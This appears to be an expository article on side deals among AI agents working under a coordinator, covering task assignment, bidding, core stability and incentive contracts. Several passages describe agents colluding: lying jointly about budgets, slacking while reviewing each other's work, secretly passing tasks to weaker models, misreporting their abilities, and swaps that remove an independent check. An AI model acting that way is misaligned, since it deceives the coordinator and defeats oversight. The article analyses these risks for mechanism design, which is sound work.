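# Side arrangements among AI agents that get their tasks from a coordinator

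## How a coordinator assigns tasks, and what agents could change among themselves

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads its instructions, uses a tool such as a web search or a code editor, looks at the result and decides what to do next. Large jobs now often go to several agents at once. A coordinator then decides which agent does what, how much each may spend, and whether the combined result is good enough. The coordinator may be a person, an ordinary program or another AI model.

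Agents can agree among themselves to change the coordinator's plan. Two agents may swap tasks if each would be better off with the other's. One may also pay another to take over a piece of work, lend it unused budget, or agree with it on what to tell the coordinator. A side arrangement is any agreement among agents, binding or not, that changes who does what, who holds which resource or what the agents report, without the coordinator having assigned the change. If something enforces the terms, such as a program or a court, the arrangement is a side contract.

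An agent's type is its ability and its cost for each task. Often the agent knows its type better than the coordinator or the other agents do, and the type is then private information. A coordinator that knew every type could work out the best plan by itself, but real coordinators have to guess the types or ask the agents.

### Orchestrators and workers

The usual design has one model directing several others. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such system in unusual detail. When a user asks a question, a lead agent draws up a plan and creates subagents, typically three to five at a time, which search in parallel. Each subagent sees only its own conversation and sends its findings to the lead agent, which decides whether to request more research. At the end, a separate agent adds the citations.

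The lead agent has to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions did this badly. When the lead agent told subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Agents were also poor at judging how much effort a question needed, so Anthropic wrote budgets into the prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. Extra effort costs money because providers bill by the token (a word fragment), and these systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

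An agent can exceed a budget that is only stated in its prompt. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) introduces PORCHESTRA, a system in which the surrounding program tracks how much of each budget has been used. The orchestrator sets each worker's task and resources and can see what remains of the budgets. When a worker runs out, the program pauses it and notifies the orchestrator, which can either terminate the worker or change its task or resources and let it resume with everything it has learned so far. If the overall budget runs out first, the system returns whatever results it has.

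How should a coordinator divide a budget in the first place? Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, split the question in two. A controller model estimates, for each phase of a coding job, how many tokens would bring that phase to about half of its potential quality and how many to about 90 percent. A conventional program then fits a curve to each phase,

$$f_i(x_i) = a_i\,(1 - e^{-b_i x_i}),$$

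where $x_i$ is the money spent on phase $i$, $a_i$ is the best quality the phase can reach and $b_i$ measures how quickly extra money stops helping. The program looks for the split that makes the sum of the curves as large as possible within the total budget. At that split, every phase that gets any money has the same slope, $f_i'(x_i) = \lambda$: the last cent buys the same improvement everywhere. A phase whose very first cent would buy less than $\lambda$ gets nothing.

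On 150 programming tasks, with half the money an unlimited run would have used, a variant that multiplies the phases' qualities instead of adding them kept 94.4 percent of the unlimited run's quality, compared with 88.1 percent when the controller model split the money directly. The experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are far weaker than today's models, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about a current coordinator. The condition on the slopes doesn't depend on the models in this way. Wherever two phases have different slopes, moving some money from one to the other improves the job, and the agents running those phases may notice this before the coordinator does.

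What agents can change among themselves depends on the product. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, the current guide to its hosted agents, describes delegation that goes only one level deep. The main agent can hand work to subagents, but they cannot hand it on. The agents do share a filesystem, which is the most obvious channel between them. If the user sets a spending cap, it covers the whole session rather than each worker. OpenAI's multi-agent mode includes subcontracting as an ordinary feature. A subagent gets the same actions as the top agent, including creating further subagents, sending messages and assigning more work to an existing agent, and the tree of agents has no fixed depth.

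Some designs leave agents almost no room to change their assignments among themselves. In Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, a model writes a script that runs up to a thousand agents, collects their results in its own variables and determines what runs next. No one can change the script's plan by persuasion while it runs. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project that turns physics mathematics into machine-checkable proofs, uses a model as the orchestrator but isolates each worker. The orchestrator fixes the worker's role, instructions, files and grade of model, and the worker acts on those alone and may never learn that there are other workers.

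### Bidding instead of assigning

All of these coordinators choose the worker themselves. The older alternative is to let workers put themselves forward. Its standard form is the Contract Net Protocol, which Reid Smith and Randall Davis worked out around 1980 for networks of cooperating computers. The agent that has a task to place is the manager, and the agents that might do it are potential contractors. Kraus (1996), in *An overview of incentive contracting*, and Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues (2025), in *COALESCE*, describe the same sequence:

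1. Announce. The manager tells the other agents that the task exists and invites proposals.
2. Bid. Each free agent looks over the announcements, perhaps from several managers, and bids for the tasks it suits.
3. Award. The manager compares the bids, accepts one and rejects the rest. The accepted bid is the contract.
4. Report. The contractor does the work and reports back, and the manager monitors progress and processes the result.

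Bidding is useful because the manager can learn each agent's type from its bid instead of having to know it beforehand. But a bid is reliable only if the bidder is honest and knows its own abilities. Kraus points out that the protocol assumes honesty. All the agents share a goal, so they volunteer correct information about themselves and do their best once they have the job. Agents with aims of their own need a reason to do either. Bhatt and colleagues add a difficulty specific to language models. The models' skills are hard to quantify and their performance varies between attempts, so a manager may not know how to compare two bids even when both are sincere.

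Kraus also reviews two early modifications that bear on side arrangements. Thomas Malone and colleagues had managers pick the contractor with the earliest estimated finishing time. In their simulations, large errors in those estimates did little damage to the schedule. This is mildly encouraging for coordinators that rely on guesses, but the simulated workers were workstations that differed mainly in speed, and an error about speed delays a result without making it worse. Tuomas Sandholm, working on deliveries by independent dispatch centres, dropped the assumption that agents share a goal. A centre bid for a set of deliveries only if the highest price on offer exceeded its own extra cost, and the price paid was halfway between the offer and the bid. The centres were in effect trading tasks for money without a coordinator, and total transport costs fell in the experiments.

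Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature that falls between assignment and bidding. A lead agent puts tasks on a shared list. The lead can assign them, or a teammate that has finished its work can claim the next free task. A file lock prevents two teammates from claiming the same one. Teammates can message each other directly. Because no one compares bids, a claimed task goes to whichever teammate is free first, which may not be the one best at it.

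### The assignment problem

Some systems now treat splitting a job and matching workers to the parts as separate problems. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), a planner breaks the job into subtasks without looking at individual workers, and a separate matcher then picks the workers for each subtask. Side arrangements can affect both stages, but the matching stage is easier to analyze mathematically.

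Suppose there are as many agents as tasks and each agent has room for exactly one. Write $c_{ij}$ for what it costs agent $i$ to do task $j$, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if agent $i$ gets task $j$ and 0 if not. The assignment problem is to choose the $x_{ij}$ so as to

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i \sum_j c_{ij}\,x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every task } j, \qquad \sum_j x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every agent } i.$$

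A computer can solve this one-to-one form of the problem quickly, even for thousands of agents. Versions in which agents take several tasks, or tasks interact, can be much harder. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, recommend giving the matching to an algorithm of this kind, and note that the skills fed into it may themselves be an AI agent's predictions. These inputs are where the method is most vulnerable to side arrangements, because an algorithm given the wrong $c_{ij}$ finds the best assignment for those values, which may not be the best one for the true values.

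Take two agents, A and B, and two tasks, X and Y, with these costs:

| | Task X | Task Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 | 2 |
| Agent B | 9 | 3 |

The coordinator gives Y to A and X to B, for a total cost of 2 + 9 = 11. This is an understandable mistake, because a coordinator that starts with Y and looks for the cheapest agent will pick A, leaving only B for X. A is cheaper than B at both tasks, but it saves 5 units on X and only 1 on Y.

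If the agents swap, A does X for 4 and B does Y for 3, so the total cost falls from 11 to 7. The joint gain, the sum of the parties' gains over the coordinator's assignment, is 11 − 7 = 4. B's cost drops from 9 to 3, a saving of 6, but A's rises from 2 to 4, a loss of 2. If each agent cares about its own cost, A will refuse.

B can fix this with a side payment, which is anything of value (money, tokens, computing time or a return favour) that makes the arrangement acceptable to A. If the payment is $p$, A gains $p - 2$ and B gains $6 - p$, so any payment between 2 and 6 benefits both. Sandholm's halfway rule would set $p$ at 4, giving each agent a gain of 2. The size of the payment doesn't change the total gain, but it determines how A and B split it, and agents that cannot see each other's costs may haggle over it until they lose the deal.

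### Kinds of side arrangement

Exchanging X and Y is a swap, the simplest kind of side arrangement. Each agent still does one task, and the only change to the plan is which agent does which task.

In a subcontract, the agent that received the task stays answerable for it while another does the work. Suppose A had room for two tasks and its costs added up. B could then pay A to do X as well as Y. This would cost A an extra 4 and save B 9, so both would gain at any price between 4 and 9. Their joint gain would be 5, more than the swap yields. Unless someone told the coordinator, it would believe that B did X. Bhatt and colleagues built COALESCE for similar deals with outside contractors instead of fellow workers. An agent compares the cost of doing a subtask itself with a contractor's price plus allowances for delay, data transfer, integration and risk. Over 240 real language-model tasks, outsourcing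 cut costs by 20.3 percent when the agent sometimes tried a contractor at random. Without that experimenting, the saving shrank to 1.9 percent, so comparing costs was not enough to find the good deals.

Agents can also keep their assigned tasks and transfer resources. Suppose the coordinator gives A and B a budget of 6 units each under its original plan. A needs only 2 for Y, but B needs 9 for X and will stop at 6 with the task unfinished. If A gives B 3 of its 4 spare units, B finishes, and the two tasks still take 11 units in total. In Hamri and Talgam-Cohen's model, unequal slopes would make this trade worthwhile.

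In a joint misreport, agents change only what they tell the coordinator. Suppose the coordinator has given task X to agent A, is unsure how much budget X needs, and asks both A and B. They agree to answer 9. The coordinator budgets 9, A spends 4, and the two share the remaining 5. Both agents have to lie, because an honest answer from B would have exposed A.

In joint slacking, the corresponding agreement about effort, A and B review each other's work, both cut corners, and each passes what the other has done. Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard in teams. When the boss sees only the joint result, each member is tempted to leave the effort to the others. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that designers might remove this temptation from AI agents, which need not dislike work. They add that the problem could also get worse, because AI agents may be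 able to cheat together in ways people cannot detect.

Misreports and slacking are collusion, meaning side arrangements that serve their members at the expense of the coordinator's objective. They do this by design, but the other kinds of side arrangement can also do harm. Suppose that A wrote a program and X is the task of testing it. The swap still saves 4 units, but A now tests its own work, so the coordinator loses the independent check it wanted. The cost table doesn't include that loss. A harm or benefit that falls on someone outside the deal is an outside effect, and the same swap can be a plain improvement or a serious breach depending on whether it has one.

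### What an AI agent could gain, and what it could pay with

All this assumes that A minds losing 2 units, as a human contractor would. For an AI agent, it is an open question what those units measure, and there are a few quite different answers.

In the most literal case, the money belongs to someone else. Kraus proposed building agents that value money, with their profits going to their owners. If A and B belong to two companies that each pay for their own agent's computing, costs and side payments have their ordinary market meaning, and the agents bargain much as brokers do.

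A second answer is whatever training has made the agent pursue. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen compare an AI agent to the utility-maximising agent of economics, except that people program its "utility" or a machine learns it. If developers reward a worker for the score on its own subtask, the worker has a motive to get rid of a task it is likely to fail, because failing would lower its reward. How far the comparison holds is uncertain. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen concede that responsiveness to incentives is less clear in AI agents than in people and depends on training. Hadfield and Koh add that even if such agents do optimise something, their makers cannot be sure what it is.

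The third answer assumes only that the agent wants to finish its task. If a worker has to stop when it reaches its own token cap, extra tokens are useful to it. But the cap has to apply to each worker separately. In Anthropic's hosted system, the limit covers the whole session, so a token that B saves is already available to every agent, and B can hardly offer it to A in exchange for anything.

Some agents have no stake of their own, such as copies of one model that share a goal and have no separate score or budget. The benevolent agents of the Contract Net are the classic example. A would then take X without payment, because doing so lowers the team's total from 11 to 7 and A's only goal is to lower that total. Agents may still pass tasks to each other, and the coordinator may still object, but there are no profits to divide and so no need for side payments. Copies of one model may also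 have little to trade. In OpenAI's system, all subagents run on the same model with the same tools, so their costs for a task should differ mostly because of what each has already read. Anthropic's hosted system lets a user combine stronger and weaker models, whose costs can differ widely.

If agents do have a stake, they still need something to offer in return. Kraus considered barter, where B would promise to help A with a later task, but thought it a poor basis for cooperation because A may never need help, or B may be unable to give it. In the example, B would have to find a favour that is worth at least 2 to A, costs B no more than 6, and comes when A can use it.

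Hadfield and Koh identify the same gap, starting from research on human firms. Colleagues in firms rely heavily on relational contracts, which are informal understandings that hold because both sides value the future relationship. Payments typically underpin these understandings, which are efficient because one party can transfer value to the other. Hadfield and Koh observe that AI agents are mostly trained on narrow goals, such as the number of customers served. An agent like that has no use for a payment unless it helps the agent serve customers. Someone would have to build what the agents lack, and Hadfield and Koh suggest some form of money or record-keeping. Records would let agents remember who kept a bargain and avoid those who broke one, but agents might erase or falsify the records. To make bargains enforceable in court, Hadfield and Koh discuss giving agents legal personhood, with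 assets in their own name that the court could seize.

Current orchestration products give agents few ways to compensate each other. A worker in OpenAI's system can send a message or assign work, and one in Anthropic's can leave a file where others will find it, so agents can offer each other little besides help and information. That is enough when both agents gain from the swap itself, but it may not be enough in the case of A and B, where one side has to be compensated.

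### Four views

Views differ on how much side deals between agents matter. One view is that a correct assignment leaves nothing to trade. If the coordinator has minimised total cost and set the right payments, the outcome lies in the core, which means that no group of agents can make all its members better off by breaking away. A second view is that coordinators get assignments wrong, as in the case of X and Y, and that side deals are the cheapest way to correct the mistakes because the agents know their own costs. A third is that side deals defeat the coordinator's purpose, because agents free to trade tasks are also free to agree on false reports and poor work, and because even an honest swap can undo a safeguard. A fourth is that there will be few side deals, good or bad, because agents unsure of each other's abilities will mostly fail to agree on who should do what and at what price.

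## The view that a correct assignment leaves nothing to trade

Agents have a reason to make a side deal only if it produces a gain they can share. If the coordinator knows how many resources each agent would use on each task and has chosen the assignment that uses the fewest in total, no such gain remains. On this view, continued trading of tasks is evidence of a bad assignment, and the remedy is to compute a better one, which would make a ban on trading unnecessary.

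The idea is older than AI. *Notes on "Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities"* (Heckman, 2023) describes how Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann, in 1957, first found the assignment a planner would want and then asked whether people choosing for themselves would stick to it.

### Why no swap pays

Suppose that in the cheapest assignment agent $i$ has task $j$ and agent $k$ has task $l$. If they swap, their joint gain is

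$$G = (c_{ij} + c_{kl}) - (c_{il} + c_{kj}).$$

All other agents keep their tasks, so the total cost falls by exactly $G$. If $G$ were above zero, the new assignment would cost less than the cheapest one, which is impossible. Side payments don't change $G$, so they can't make the deal worthwhile. The argument also covers larger groups, since anything a group saves by reshuffling its own tasks lowers the total cost by the same amount.

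Larger groups matter because an assignment can be wrong even when no two agents would gain by swapping tasks. Suppose three agents in a circle each have a task that takes them 2 units of effort. Each could do the next agent's task with 1 unit and the remaining task with 5. If any two of them swap, their combined effort rises from 4 units to 6. If all three take the next agent's task, the total drops from 6 units to 3. A coordinator that stopped once no pair would gain by swapping would miss this, and the three agents could still make a deal that saves 3 units.

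The proof also assumes that the coordinator considered every option the agents have. In the example of agents A and B, the correct assignment gives X to A and Y to B, at a total cost of 7. But if A has room for both tasks, B can pay A to do Y as well, which costs A 2 and saves B 3, for a net gain of 1. This deal is available if the coordinator limited each agent to one task just to keep the problem simple, but not if the agents can't manage more. The proof also requires the costs to be the agents' own. If the coordinator's table lists only tokens, an agent that minds getting a low score may see a gain in a swap.

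### Pay that keeps agents in place

Even under a correct assignment, an agent may prefer another agent's task. Suppose the coordinator pays the same for X and Y, and A has X but would save 2 by having Y instead. A can't buy Y from B, because A would offer at most 2 and B would want at least 6 to take X. But in Anthropic's experimental agent teams, agents claim tasks from a shared list, so A could claim Y first without B's consent. That would leave X to B and bring the total cost back to 11.

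Where agents choose for themselves, the pay has to steer them. Let $w_X$ and $w_Y$ be the pay for the two tasks. A prefers X if $w_X - 4 \ge w_Y - 2$, and B prefers Y if $w_Y - 3 \ge w_X - 9$. Together these give

$$2 \le w_X - w_Y \le 6.$$

Both agents want Y if X pays less than 2 more than Y, and both want X if it pays over 6 more. If the difference is between 2 and 6, each agent prefers the task that the cheapest assignment gives it, so neither wants to switch. The side payment in the original swap also had to be between 2 and 6.

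No difference in pay between X and Y would keep both A and B in the wrong assignment, because A would stay with Y only if X paid at most 2 more than Y, and B would stay with X only if X paid at least 6 more than Y.

### The core and the assignment game

Game theorists extend the idea to groups of any size with the core. Let $N$ be the set of all participants, let $v(S)$ be the most that a group $S$ can earn on its own, and let $u_i$ be what participant $i$ receives. The core, a definition that Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Full characterization of core for nonlinear optimization games*, credit to Gillies and Shapley, is the set

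$$\Big\{\,u \;:\; \sum_{i \in N} u_i = v(N), \quad \sum_{i \in S} u_i \ge v(S) \ \text{ for every group } S \subseteq N \,\Big\}.$$

The equation means that the payoffs add up to exactly what everyone earns together. The inequalities mean that no group could earn more on its own. If the members of $S$ received less than $v(S)$ between them, they could break away, earn $v(S)$, and divide it so that each received more.

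$v(S)$ depends on what the agents are free to do. If they can only reshuffle the tasks the coordinator gave them, under a correct assignment $v(S)$ is what the members of $S$ already earn. The only outcome in the core is then the coordinator's assignment with no side payments.

The classic study of participants with more freedom is by Shapley and Shubik (1971), in *The assignment game I*. Shapley and Shubik describe a housing market in which each seller has one house, each buyer wants one, and money can pass between any of them. To apply it to tasks, let the agents be the sellers, each with room for one task, and let each task have an owner who is the buyer. Suppose a finished task is worth 12 to its owner. The joint profit $a_{ij}$ of agent $i$ and the owner of task $j$ is then 12 minus the agent's cost:

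| | Owner of X | Owner of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8 | 10 |
| Agent B | 3 | 9 |

The best pairing is A with X and B with Y, for a total of 17. Shapley and Shubik proved that a game of this kind always has a core, whatever the numbers and however many agents and tasks there are. Their proof uses linear programming:

1. Allow fractions, so that an agent may split itself among several tasks. Maximise $\sum_i \sum_j a_{ij} x_{ij}$, where no agent's shares and no task's shares add up to more than 1.
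2. Some assignment without fractions reaches this maximum. Vazirani (2023), in *LP-Duality Theory and the Cores of Games*, explains that the corners of the set of possible solutions all consist of whole numbers, and a linear programme always has a solution at a corner.
3. Every linear programme has a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual looks for profits $u_i$ for the agents and $t_j$ for the owners that have the smallest possible sum, subject to $u_i + t_j \ge a_{ij}$ for every pair.
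4. A solution to the dual therefore hands out exactly what the best assignment earns, and gives every pair at least what it could earn alone. Larger groups can only divide into pairs, so no group gains by leaving.

For A and B, these conditions amount to the same pay gap of 2 to 6, plus the requirements that no agent works below cost and no owner pays more than 12. The lowest pay that satisfies them is 5 for X and 3 for Y, and the highest is 12 for X and 10 for Y. Shapley and Shubik show that the core always has two such extremes, one best for every seller and the other best for every buyer.

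Even the lowest pay exceeds A's cost by 1, because A could otherwise earn 1 by taking Y. A coordinator that owns both tasks and assigns them itself can save that 1 by paying 4 and 3, and A and B will still have no worthwhile swap.

The result is stronger when the coordinator can start extra copies of a model. Vazirani proves that an agent makes a profit in the core only if every best assignment includes it. With three identical copies for two tasks, each copy is missing from at least one best assignment, so core pay just covers each copy's cost.

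Shapley and Shubik acknowledge that the core depends on what a group can achieve, not on what it can prevent. Without a task owner, A and B earn nothing, so the core sets no minimum for the two of them together. Yet if both refused to work for less than 12, the owners might have to give in.

Shapley and Shubik also describe a horse market in which five buyers and five sellers trade at a price between \$21 and \$21.50. If the fifth buyer withdrew, the total gain would fall from \$57 to \$56, but the price would drop to between \$20 and \$21. They ask whether the other four buyers would pay, say, fifty cents each to get the fifth to withdraw. Such a deal would be a side arrangement at the sellers' expense, even though the market's outcome is in the core.

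### When no division is stable

Suppose a job needs two agents, one to write a program and one to review it, and three agents are available. Any two of them can earn 10 together. All three also earn only 10, because the third has nothing to add. For a division $u_1, u_2, u_3$ to be in the core, each pair must get at least 10:

$$u_1 + u_2 \ge 10, \qquad u_1 + u_3 \ge 10, \qquad u_2 + u_3 \ge 10.$$

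Adding these inequalities counts every agent twice, so $2(u_1 + u_2 + u_3) \ge 30$ and the three agents need at least 15 in total. They have only 10, so the core is empty. If the first two agents take 5 each, the third can offer one of them 6 and keep 4. The agent left out can then make a better offer to one of those two, and the bargaining can continue indefinitely.

The assignment game avoids this because it has two sides, and agents pair only with tasks. *The Complexity of Matching Games* (2022) explains that the core may be empty when any agent can pair with any other. It also gives a test based on what would happen if each agent could split itself between two half-partnerships, each worth half as much as a full one. The core is non-empty exactly when these half-partnerships are worth no more in total than the best set of full ones. Here the three agents could form three half-partnerships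 worth 5 each, for a total of 15, while the best full partnership earns 10, so the core is empty.

The core can be empty even when no agent is superfluous. *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (2015) gives an example in which each pair of agents earns 3/4 and all three together earn 1. Keeping all three together is strictly the best plan, but however they divide the 1, some pair gains by leaving, because preventing this would take a total of at least 9/8. This counts against the view more than the first example does, because the coordinator's plan is the best possible and still unstable.

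A coordinator could pay the agents to stay. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) calculates the smallest outside payment that stops agents from breaking away. If a job needs any $q$ of $n$ identical agents, the payment is $n/q - 1$ times the job's value. In the example where the job is worth 10, the payment is half of that, so the coordinator adds 5 on condition that no one leaves, and each agent gets 5. The payment can be much higher in large groups. As long as separate groups never lose by merging, it is at most $\sqrt{n} - 1$ times what all the agents earn together, and some games with many agents come close to that limit. For 100 agents, the limit is nine times their joint earnings.

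How much this matters depends on whether agents can leave. Two agents that belong to outside companies may be able to take a job and its proceeds with them, but agents inside a closed system, where the coordinator hands out the tasks and the pay, usually can't.

Tasks that affect each other are a more common difficulty. Du and colleagues show that when the value of one match depends on the others, even a two-sided game can have an empty core. Checking whether it does is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Agents that write parts of the same program are in this position, because how well one part works often depends on which agent wrote the part it connects to.

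### Paying for success

So far, every agent has finished every task, and agents have differed only in cost. But AI agents sometimes fail, some more often than others. Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, study a coordinator that can't observe effort and pays only for success. A finished task is worth 1 to the coordinator. An agent succeeds with probability $p$ if it makes an effort, which costs it $c$, and otherwise fails.

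An agent promised a payment $\alpha$ for success expects to earn $\alpha p - c$ if it works, where $p is its probability of success and $c$ is its cost of working. It will work only if $\alpha \ge c/p$. Bollini and colleagues call $c/p$ the critical value, and it is the only fact about the agent that affects its incentives. For example, an agent with a cost of 0.2 and a success probability of 0.5 has a critical value of 0.4, while one with a cost of 0.3 and a success probability of 0.9 has a critical value of about 0.33. The second agent has a higher cost but needs a smaller payment for success, because it collects the payment more often.

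The coordinator's profit still depends on the success probability itself, so it can disagree with the agents about who should do the task. Suppose a large model always succeeds, at a cost of 0.25, and a small one succeeds one time in ten, at a cost of 0.01, with a single attempt each. The coordinator prefers the large model and offers it 0.25 for success, just enough to make it work, which leaves a profit of 0.75. The small model's critical value is 0.1. If the large model secretly passes it the task, the small model expects to earn 0.1 × 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.015. The large model would have earned nothing by doing the task itself, so the two have a joint gain of 0.015, while the coordinator's expected profit falls to 0.075.

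This happens although the assignment is correct and the coordinator knows both agents' abilities. The proof about swaps doesn't apply, because the loss from failure falls mostly on the coordinator, who isn't party to the deal. The right payment restores the result. At a payment of $\alpha$, handing the job over produces a joint gain of

$$(0.1\,\alpha - 0.01) - (\alpha - 0.25) = 0.24 - 0.9\,\alpha,$$

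which disappears once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.267. The coordinator gives up less than 0.02 of its profit and the deal no longer pays.

Making sure that the small model doesn't even want the job would be much more expensive. Castiglioni, Chen and Li (2025), in *Algorithmic Fair Contracts*, study payments that meet this stricter standard, under which no agent prefers another's combination of task and pay. The pay gap of 2 to 6 also meets it. They show that a coordinator who knows all costs and probabilities can always find such payments, but that they can cost it almost all of its profit, even with two agents and one task. In the example with the two models, any payment large enough for the large model also attracts the small one, so the coordinator has to give the job to the small model, and its profit is at most 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A coordinator that only wants to prevent side deals doesn't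 need to meet this standard.

### When only the agents know their abilities

To find the payment of 0.267, the coordinator had to know both models' costs and success probabilities. Bollini and colleagues mainly study the case where it doesn't know these. Each agent knows its own type, while the coordinator knows only how likely each type is. Before the agents report, the coordinator announces a rule that turns their reports into an assignment and a payment.

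Getting honest reports costs the coordinator money. Suppose that agent C is equally likely to be strong (success probability 0.9, cost 0.3) or weak (success probability 0.5, cost 0.2). A coordinator that could see C's type would pay the critical value and earn 0.6 from a strong C or 0.3 from a weak one, an average of 0.45. If it relied on C's report to set the payment, a strong C would claim to be weak and collect 0.4 for success instead of 0.33. The best the coordinator can do with C alone is to offer 0.4 whatever C reports, which earns it 0.42 on average.

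With several agents, the most profitable rule gives each report a score and assigns the task to the agent with the highest positive score. Writing $r$ for the critical value and $\mu$ for the probability of a type, the score of a weak agent that might have been strong is

$$p_{\text{weak}}(1 - r_{\text{weak}}) - (r_{\text{weak}} - r_{\text{strong}})\,\frac{\mu_{\text{strong}}}{\mu_{\text{weak}}}\,p_{\text{strong}}.$$

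The first term is the profit from a weak agent whose type the coordinator can see. The second is the extra pay that a strong agent would collect because the coordinator is also willing to hire weak ones. A weak C therefore scores 0.3 − 0.06 = 0.24, while a strong C has no deduction and scores 0.6. With more than two types, the scores may need to be adjusted into a consistent order, but a computer can still work out the rule quickly.

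In this example, private information costs the coordinator 0.03 out of 0.45, but it can cost far more. With $N$ agents and $K$ possible types for each, Bollini and colleagues prove that the coordinator can always secure at least $1/(NK)$ of the profit it would make if it could see the types. Choosing one agent and one payment in advance is enough to secure this share. They also construct cases in which no rule secures more than $8/(NK)$. For ten agents with ten possible types each, the guarantee is 1 percent, and in the worst cases the coordinator can't get more than 8 percent.

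A best rule may not exist when there are several tasks. Bollini and colleagues prove this with an example of two agents and two tasks. On the first task, each agent resembles the large model with probability 0.99 and the small one with probability 0.01. The coordinator wants to keep the small type off this task, but the small type gains 0.015 by posing as the large one. Only the small type can do the second task, at a cost of 0.2 and with a success probability of 0.1. The coordinator can therefore reward an agent for admitting that it is the small type by giving it a tiny chance of the second task at an enormous payment.

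If that chance is one in a thousand, the payment has to be 152, for a task worth 1. The coordinator loses money whenever it pays this, but the second task still raises its overall profit from at most about 0.743 to at least 0.747. Halving the chance and roughly doubling the payment always raises the profit slightly. Reducing the chance to zero removes the reward, so the profit can approach its upper limit but never reach it.

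This is less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds. For a fixed number of agents, Bollini and colleagues give an efficient method that gets as close to the limit as the coordinator likes. A best rule also exists if payments are capped, as they are for any coordinator with a fixed budget.

The model's omissions are a more serious problem for the view. Its conditions ensure that no agent gains by lying or slacking alone while the others are honest. Agents in the model can't pay each other or pass on tasks, and either ability could stop the rule from working.

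For example, suppose there is also an agent D, and the coordinator knows that D has a success probability of 0.5 and a cost of 0.23. D's score is 0.27, between the scores of a strong and a weak C. The most profitable rule therefore gives C the task for a payment of 0.33 if C reports that it is strong, and gives D the task for 0.46 if C reports that it is weak. In theory, the coordinator earns 0.435 on average, more than the 0.42 it would earn by always offering C 0.4.

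If D can subcontract, a weak C can do D's job for 0.2 instead of 0.23 with the same chance of success. C and D together gain 0.03, and the coordinator loses nothing. But the coordinator had passed over the cheaper agent on purpose, so that a strong C would lose the work by claiming to be weak. With subcontracting, a strong C can claim to be weak, let D win the task at 0.46, and then do the work for D. Together they earn 0.9 × 0.46 − 0.3 = 0.114, when they would have earned nothing if C had been honest, and the coordinator's profit drops from 0.6 to 0.486. The coordinator's average profit over strong and weak types is then 0.378. It would have earned more by simply offering C 0.4, and under that offer C would never have gained by handing the task to D.

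## The view that side deals correct the coordinator's mistakes

To work out the best assignment by itself, a coordinator needs to know how much effort each task would take each agent. For ten agents and ten tasks, that is a hundred numbers, and for a thousand of each, it is a million. Two agents considering a swap need only four of these numbers, and each may already know two of them. On this view, a coordinator should make an initial assignment and let the agents improve it by trading tasks.

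Some relevant facts don't exist yet when the coordinator makes its plan. An agent that has just read through a large code repository can do the next task there with less work than one that hasn't, and an agent halfway through a task may find that it is twice as big as anyone expected. The coordinator can ask about such things, but it has to ask at the right moment and may have to pay for an honest answer, as it did with agent C. Agents that are free to trade have a reason to use what they know without waiting to be asked.

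### Cattle, crops and the first assignment

The classic form of this argument comes from the economist Ronald Coase, whose *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) describes a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm and eat the crops. Adding a third steer to the herd would destroy another \$3 worth of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs the rancher \$3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer up to \$3 to keep the herd at two, and a rancher who keeps the third steer anyway gives up that money. The steer costs the rancher \$3 in both cases, so the law changes who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

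A coordinator's assignment plays the same role as the law. If the coordinator gives X to A and Y to B, they keep their tasks. If it mistakenly gives Y to A and X to B, they swap, and B pays A between 2 and 6. Either way, A does X and B does Y at a total cost of 7, and the mistake changes only how much money each agent ends up with.

The argument depends on two conditions. The parties' rights must be clear at the start, because otherwise they have nothing definite to trade. Making a deal must also cost nothing, which Coase calls a very unrealistic assumption. A party has to find a partner, tell it the terms, negotiate, draw up the contract and check that the other side keeps to it. If this costs more than the deal would gain, the original assignment stands, including any mistakes. The swap between A and B gains 4, so it is worth making only if the negotiation costs less than 4.

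Bargaining uses resources, which also explains why anyone would want a coordinator. In Coase's account of the firm, an administrative decision replaces the bargains that members would otherwise have to strike, and this is worthwhile when deciding uses fewer resources than bargaining. A coordinator and its agents are a small firm in this sense. The case for side deals therefore applies only to decisions that the agents could fix with fewer resources than the coordinator would need to get them right.

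Coase also noticed that a rancher might enlarge the herd just to get a bigger payment for shrinking it, but he thought this manoeuvring before the bargain wouldn't affect the final outcome. AI agents that claim tasks from a shared list could similarly claim tasks they don't intend to do and sell them to other agents. The tasks might still reach the right agents, but the race to claim them would use up tokens and time.

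### Why a deal that suits everyone raises the total

Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2011), in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, prove a precise version of the argument. In their model, a finite number of agents hold a finite number of indivisible items, which can be tasks or resources. Agent $i$ attaches a value $u_i(P)$ to what it holds under allocation $P$. For tasks, the value is minus the cost. A deal moves the agents from $P$ to another allocation $Q$, and agent $i$ pays an amount $m_i$, which is negative if the agent receives money. The payments add up to zero. An agent agrees only if the deal leaves it strictly better off:

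$$u_i(Q) - u_i(P) > m_i.$$

The result is that payments acceptable to every party exist exactly when the deal raises the total value of all the agents' holdings. The proof has two halves:

1. Suppose every party agrees. Add up their inequalities. The payments cancel, which leaves the parties' combined gain in value greater than zero. All other agents hold what they held before, so the total for everyone rises by the same amount.
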